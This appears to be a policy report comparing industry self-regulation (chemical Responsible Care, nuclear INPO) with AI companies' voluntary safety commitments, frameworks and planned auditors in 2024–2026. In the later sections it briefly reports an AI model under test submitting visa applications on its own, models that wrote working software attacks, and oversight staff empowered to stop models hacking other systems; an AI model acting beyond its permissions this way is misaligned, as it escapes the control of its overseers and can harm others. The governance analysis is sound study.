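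The programme had no real sanctions for either pollution or accidents, so sanctions can't explain why the results differ. A likelier explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A company may follow safety advice out of self-interest but ignore advice on pollution.

The benefit may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that either the programme helped mainly in its early years or the rest of the industry caught up.

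### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care had trouble showing that its members followed even simple rules. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but reviewers looked at a company's management and didn't check whether it was breaking the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

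When King and Lenox's findings received press attention in 2002, the industry responded by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That year the association also approved outside certification for the whole programme. From 2005 members had to hire independent auditors and renew their certificates every three years.

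Researchers tested the effect of third-party certification by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed small improvements, but the rule evidently didn't produce large ones.

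The auditors certified management practices, and a company can have an excellent system for setting pollution targets but still set easy ones. In Gujarat, auditors measured the pollution itself, and a regulator could close the worst factories. These studies also can't isolate the effect of the threat of expulsion. That threat had existed on paper for years, and a company that lost its membership could stay in business, unlike a broker expelled from FINRA.

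### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant. Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. They watch people work, report problems to the plant's top executives and grade the plant. The lowest grade is 5.

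INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with competitors' chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session at which INPO shows them a ranking of plants from best to worst. INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, can. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and report that INPO had twice revealed its own assessment to the agency.

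### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was a severe test of this system. The most detailed account is a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's top executives. It returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave Peach Bottom a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent another team, but found management defensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 and warned its chief executive about complacent operators. In October, INPO saw some improvement and improved the grade to 4.

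But control room operators were sleeping on duty. Late in 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management without success, then went to the NRC. The NRC received their report on 24 March 1987 and ordered the plant to shut down a week later, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). INPO had been warning the company for more than two years, but had raised the plant's grade five months before the shutdown.

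After the shutdown, INPO told a committee of the company's board in August that the fundamental approach to running nuclear plants had not changed, and in September it lowered the grade to 5 again. When Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation, an executive resisted, then agreed. Witnesses had described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

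In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to share the letter with the NRC, its insurer and the plant's other owners. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), just over three years after INPO's first warning.

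This is some evidence against favouritism, because INPO targeted the most powerful people at a member company. But INPO does not deserve all the credit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists failures by corporate management among the reasons for the shutdown, and the plant had already been closed for nine months when Pate wrote. The NRC let it restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the shutdown's cost to the company at about $250 million, some 200 times the record $1.25 million fine that the NRC also imposed. INPO had no comparable penalty of its own.

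### Insurance as an enforcement tool

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited was on Pate's list because it already received INPO's reports. The insurer had required access to them as a condition of cover, and Philadelphia Electric had told INPO to send them from November 1984. An insurer that sees such reports can raise the premium, demand repairs or refuse to renew the policy.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion, and a precaution costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking because it saves $5 million a year on average. But a company with only $200 million to lose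 would skip it, because the company would go bankrupt before paying the rest of the damage and so would save just $1 million a year.

Full insurance at a fixed premium wouldn't help, because the company would save nothing by being careful. If the insurer inspects the plant and charges $5 million less when the precaution is in place, the company gains $1 million by taking it. But the company might never buy that much cover voluntarily, so a government may have to require it. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents, but notes that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or encourage customers to satisfy checklists rather than reduce risk.

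The insurer was entitled to INPO's reports throughout the Peach Bottom plant's decline, yet Pate's chronology includes no action by the insurer before the shutdown, so the case doesn't show that insurance worked.

### Why INPO's success is hard to measure

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later held up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Safety is not proprietary* argued that even the riskiest industries can become much safer with the right incentives and committed leaders.

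American reactors became safer after 1979, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had just seen an accident ruin a reactor, so safety would probably have improved even without INPO.

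Secrecy makes the problem worse because, without the grades, researchers can't check whether badly rated plants later had more trouble or whether INPO graded large utilities more leniently. INPO argues, plausibly, that plant staff speak more frankly when its reports stay private. But a review that the utilities commissioned in the 1980s recommended naming the best and worst plants, and the industry refused. We know Peach Bottom's grades only because Pate's letter reached the NRC's files after a scandal, so they aren't a fair sample of INPO's work.

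Critics have also questioned how reliable the NRC is as a backstop. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were unfinished across at least 62 plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits NRC interventions with restoring a healthy attitude to safety at several plants, but argues that the agency's own culture was as bad as theirs had been. Both organizations are campaign groups. The official account, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety, isn't fully independent either, because INPO helped prepare it.

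### Which differences might matter

The two programmes differed in almost every way that could affect enforcement:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A minority of chemical companies | Every nuclear utility |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by government regulation |
| What it assessed | Management practices | Management and daily operations |
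| Who checked | The company itself, with peer review from 1996 | INPO staff and people from other utilities |
| Who saw the results | The trade association | Chief executives and the insurer |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, never used | Pressure on executives and boards |
| Government backstop | Enforced pollution and safety laws, not the codes | Could shut down a plant |

King and Lenox emphasise the need for outside enforcement and informed outsiders. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King likewise argues that effective programmes need outside coercion and impartial checks. The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports this, since warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own body, achieved little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant.

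But other differences could explain the results equally well. Utilities with little competition could spend money on safety without losing customers to a cheaper rival. A serious reactor accident also threatens the owner's survival, whereas a chemical company can pollute for decades and stay profitable. If that difference matters most, INPO might have succeeded with a weaker regulator behind it, and Responsible Care might have failed to cut pollution even with a stronger one. Comparing two programmes that differ in so many ways can't establish which difference was decisive, especially when nobody has measured INPO's effect.

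The introduction of certification by outside auditors in 2005 is more informative because it left most other features of Responsible Care unchanged. The disappointing results suggest that the lack of outside auditors wasn't the program's only problem. They don't show what would have happened if the auditors had measured emissions and reported high levels to an agency that could close the plant.

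## How AI companies have kept their own safety commitments

Members of Responsible Care graded themselves on procedures and for years published little that outsiders could check. The leading AI companies made similar promises to governments in 2023 and 2024, mostly about their own conduct.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models by attacking them (red-teaming), reporting publicly on safety, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

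Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

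The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
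| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |

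The study gives two averages for weight security because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The average for labelling overstates compliance, since half the companies made no audio or images and passed automatically.

Public reporting is the most informative commitment because it is the only one that required companies to publish anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. A company that publishes the flattering part of a report and omits the awkward part is enforcing its promise selectively by choosing which requirements to follow, though some of the 16 may have had few evaluations to report.

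For the other seven commitments, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights, so the 53% isn't a compliance rate. High scores can mislead too, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later criticised its record on children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding.

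The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may not explain the gap, since the Forum's members included the leading developers, which had more staff to write reports and more people asking for them. The Forum's record looks better than that of Responsible Care, whose members cut pollution no faster than non-members, but the chemical studies measured emissions and this one measured documentation.

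### Missed deadlines and vague frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates that deadline to February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Twenty companies eventually signed. Eight still had no framework in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

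The Future of Life Institute checked nine companies again in mid-2026. Seven had signed at Seoul, and two of those, Mistral in France and Z.ai in China, had still not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral objected to the whole index, telling Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their weights openly, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). That could justify an unusual framework, but not the failure to publish one as Mistral had promised.

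The index's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several panellists share its concerns. The grades therefore depend on demanding standards that others might reject, although people can check whether a company has published a framework without accepting those standards.

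Publishing a framework satisfies part of the Seoul promise even if the framework commits the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could score 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

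The scores are low partly because the frameworks are new, while aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But vague wording also makes the frameworks harder to enforce. Many say that the company "may consider" pausing, or will act "as appropriate". Such promises are hard to break, and outsiders can't measure how often companies break them.

### Breaking a rule, rewriting it or reading it narrowly

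When a company's own rule becomes burdensome, the company can break it, change it before acting, or decide that it doesn't cover the case. Only breaking the rule counts as a violation, so a developer could have no violations even if its rules had never made it give anything up.

The clearest breaches on record are small ones that Anthropic reported itself. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of safety evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin that its policy required (Anthropic 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may be true, but the company that broke the policy also judged how serious the breaches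 were and rewrote the rule.

In another revision, which it called minor, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, just as the standard was about to take effect. It applied to a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, that Anthropic activated for the first time that month. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

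When AI companies have read their safety commitments narrowly, the issue has mostly been which models the commitments cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, which summarises safety testing, about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because it didn't consider it a frontier model. The White House commitments give some support to OpenAI's reading, since they covered only models more powerful than those already available. Google's reading is weaker because it had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and the public was already using it.

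In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also tracks the Seoul promises (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*), alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which its tests suggested the model couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

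Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute. It depends on what an ambiguous sentence means and how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI wrote the sentence and ran the tests. The dispute matters more than earlier ones because California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability that requires someone independent to be able to see what a company did, demand a justification and impose consequences. When a company enforces a voluntary framework against itself, outsiders usually get only the information it chooses to release.

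### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic had to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. A later version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

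Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. This exception was in a footnote, and many people still thought Anthropic's promise was unconditional.

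In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither commitment applies if even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

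Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly, that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone.

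Anthropic said that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind. But its models were approaching one threshold in its old policy, which required a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that point, but said that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress.

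Under its new obligations, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. It had already issued a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, as promised, although the model had not crossed the threshold.

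Observers disagree about whether this was a breach. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company won't keep. They also point out that the old rule rewarded Anthropic for denying that a model had crossed a threshold.

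By the definitions used here, Anthropic rewrote its rule rather than breaking it, because there is no evidence that it released a model the old text prohibited. But people who relied on the promise lost much the same thing as they would have from a breach. The promise was valuable because Anthropic might keep it even when doing so was against its interests, and Anthropic withdrew it when such a conflict looked likely.

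Whether the rewrite made the world less safe depends on how others would have responded to a pause. If competitors had carried on, a pause would have achieved little. But Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act. The safety argument for continuing also matches Anthropic's commercial interest, so it's impossible to tell from its public statements which mattered more.

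### Rules that depend on competitors

Three other companies had already loosened their frameworks in 2025. The changes at Google DeepMind and xAI are those that Stelling and colleagues identified:

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is medium or lower | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | A rival's unsafe release raises the overall risk and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
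| Google DeepMind | No allowance for competitors' conduct | May weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models | No clear justification |
| xAI | Commits to outside testing of its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately | May give outside testers access to unredacted documents, and may notify law enforcement | No clear justification |

OpenAI said that before relaxing a requirement under its clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It published the clause in April 2025, the day after releasing GPT-4.1 and the day before releasing o3. The timing shows that competition was intense, but not that OpenAI needed the clause for either model.

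Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might weaken its public wording while tightening its internal practice. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its wording because it learned something or just because it wanted more freedom. Anthropic did explain its changes at length.

A promise to delay only if competitors do may be reasonable on its own, but several such promises together can leave nobody obliged to stop. Suppose three developers would all prefer a joint delay to a race, and each promises to delay only if the other two do. If nobody can verify whether the others have delayed, all three continue and none breaks its promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all these proposals depend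 on verified agreement among companies in several countries, including the United States and China, and that they don't define what would trigger a pause.

### Enforcing usage rules against customers

AI companies also police their users, a problem closer to Meta's with its advertisers. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children, although xAI's usage policy banned pornographic images of real people. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale, and gave xAI a failing grade for current harms.

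In January X first responded by limiting Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers. Several days later, with regulators in several countries investigating or demanding action, it announced that no user, paying or not, could use Grok there to put real people in revealing clothes. In between, the same request could succeed or fail depending on whether the user paid. That fits the definition of selective enforcement, though X may have had an innocent reason, since it has subscribers' payment details and can trace them more easily if they break the law. But blocking the images for everyone would have protected victims better, and X was soon willing to announce such a block.

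A military customer is worth far more to an AI company than an individual subscriber. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. If a company drops its ban before signing a military contract, the work doesn't violate its policy and there is nothing to punish.

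Anthropic then enforced its remaining limits at considerable cost. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. This is strong evidence that AI companies don't always give in to their biggest customers.

Enforcing a limit is harder after a sale, because even a company willing to lose a large customer can't enforce rules against conduct it can't see. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

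Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on misuse they have stopped, including spying and influence campaigns, and Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans. These disclosures cover only sanctions the companies imposed, so they can't show whether large customers get more lenient treatment.

### Restricted releases and disclosed incidents

Developers have also given up revenue for safety without any law requiring it. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them. Anthropic initially withheld the model from the general public. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, but the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. Withholding Mythos was Anthropic's own decision, but the suspension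 of Fable 5 shows only that the government was willing to act.

The Mythos case also shows that a framework may reveal little about a company's behaviour. Anthropic's old policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability, only a promise to keep assessing it, and version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic held the model back anyway. Companies can therefore show more restraint than their rules require, perhaps because they fear being blamed for a disaster, but outsiders can't count on it.

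Anthropic has also kept promises that took real work. It says the old policy led it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it applied the required safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. It describes the burden as reasonable, so this shows that it will keep a moderately burdensome rule, but not that it would accept a long delay.

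Some voluntary disclosures also reflect badly on a company's own product. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The Future of Life Institute lists it among several reports in which Anthropic describes real attempts to misuse its Claude models, how it detected them and what it did in response.

A company that wanted only to protect its image might have kept the spying campaign quiet. But the report also presents Anthropic as having stopped the spies, and their targets might have discovered the campaign and gone public. A company gains less from hiding an incident the likelier it is to leak, so disclosure may have been easier than it looks. A dangerous result that appeared only in a company's private evaluations, shortly before a major release, would be a harder test of its honesty.

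## The industry bodies and audits planned for AI

During 2026, AI companies and American officials proposed several ways to have someone other than the developer check a model's safety, most modeled on FINRA. The early proposals put a federal agency in charge, but support for that faded. By December, six companies had promised to hire auditors and three were preparing a standards body of their own. Neither arrangement had a published penalty for breaking the rules.

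### From a supervised regulator to a private one

Thomas proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization for AI in April. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, and Google's copied FINRA's structure. The government already had a weaker, voluntary scheme. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order that let developers give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models but gave the agencies no authority to block a launch.

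The government intervened anyway. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas thinks neither the developers nor the government was happy with this improvised approach, which helps explain the interest in a permanent body.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry body on 14 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how Google's version would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

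Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The proposed body would have reported to the SEC, as FINRA does. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the plan stalled.

The companies continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There was no news of a launch by early December.

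Stan reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. Under Google's earlier proposal, a developer that refused to take part would eventually have lost access to the American market, a penalty that a private authority can't impose by itself.

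### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later reports list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review their progress. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. He also argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex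 models, which is the usual argument for letting an industry's experts supervise it.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. The deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column lists what the reported commitments leave open.

| Deadline | What each company will do | Still undecided |
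|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the audit covers, when it ends and who sees the results |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
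| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping the accord | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of December.

Some of these promises are easier to evade than others. A company without an auditor under contract on 31 December has clearly broken its promise. But the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January deadline, so a company whose committee first meets in March could claim to have kept that promise. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could meet the deadline with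 standards that require little more than it already does.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. The accord improves on the 2023 White House commitments in one respect, because outsiders will be able to check whether some of its promises are met on time.

### Who chooses the auditors, and what a missed deadline costs

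Each AI company will hire, and presumably pay, its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat did the same before the experiment there, and their auditors hid most violations. An AI company could choose a strict auditor to reassure customers or investors, but the reported commitments don't require it to. They also don't require the company to publish the auditor's findings or give them to the government.

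The Standards Authority might help by certifying auditors. That would prevent a company from hiring an auditor with no relevant skills, but the company could still choose the most lenient firm on the approved list. The three companies behind the authority would also be among the auditors' most important clients, so they would have some influence over both the auditors' fees and their certification.

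The internal teams have a different weakness, because executives can overrule them. Duball cites a New York Times report that concerns among OpenAI staff about model security went unheeded months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If that account is right, OpenAI already had people who saw a danger but couldn't make the company act on it. The accord's promise to empower oversight staff is therefore important, but one of the hardest for outsiders to verify.

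A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also notes that the companies have not defined the "critical areas" their controls are supposed to cover. According to Faisal, the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. xAI was not a member in April, so it would have to join or make other arrangements.

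*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to disclose and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

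That meeting began a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. By then the task force will know which companies have hired auditors and set standards, and it could recommend something stricter for those that haven't. Its chair, Jay Clayton, once led the SEC and so knows how a government agency supervises an SRO. The Fable 5 episode also showed that the government can stop a release when it wants to. But the companies can't tell whether a missed deadline would lead it to do so, and an unpredictable threat may encourage compliance less than a modest fine that everyone expects.

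### How the plans differ from FINRA

The Standards Authority's founders say they are following FINRA, but they have so far left out or postponed most of what lets FINRA punish anyone. Thomas's design is closer to FINRA's.

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | Joint Commitment | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerages | Three founders; rules for others not announced | Six companies, voluntary | Compulsory above a set level of training compute |
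| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Not announced | Each company pays its own costs | A levy on providers of computing power |
| Board control | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Not announced | Each company's own board | Independent governors in the majority |
| Power to inspect | Can demand records and examine firms | Not announced | Whatever the company grants its auditor | Staff audit the whole life of a model |
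| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced | None | Extra testing and monitoring; suspension and large fines from the supervisor |
| Publication | Disciplinary actions and brokers' records | Not announced | No duty to publish audits reported | Not specified |
| Government backstop | SEC | None planned | Task force with no stated penalty | A federal supervisor that can act directly |

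Compulsory membership matters most because a body can't enforce its other powers on a firm that is free to leave. A broker that FINRA expels must stop trading, but a developer that leaves a voluntary authority can still release its next model, and may gain customers if its rivals have to wait for tests.

A small membership also makes the authority more dependent on each company. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, but if three founders shared the Standards Authority's costs equally, each would provide a third of its income. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, 90 engineers would cost $90 million a year, excluding computing power, and a founder that withdrew over an unwelcome ruling would take away the funding for 30 of them.

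Thomas would avoid this by collecting the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. That would weaken the link between a developer's approval and the regulator's budget. It wouldn't remove the link completely, because Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power.

Inspection is also a problem. FINRA can require a brokerage to produce its records, but AI developers currently let outside testers in at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. A tester who needs permission to test the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

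Publishing an industry body's findings will be awkward even if the companies want it. A report that a model can help design a pathogen might be dangerous, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies. FINRA has never faced these risks. But the body could still report that a company broke a rule, and what the penalty was, without the technical details. If it published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was careful or idle, just as they can't judge INPO, whose grades are secret.

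### Laws already in force

California and the European Union have already passed laws that cover frontier models, so the companies are not free to ignore safety while they design their own regulator.

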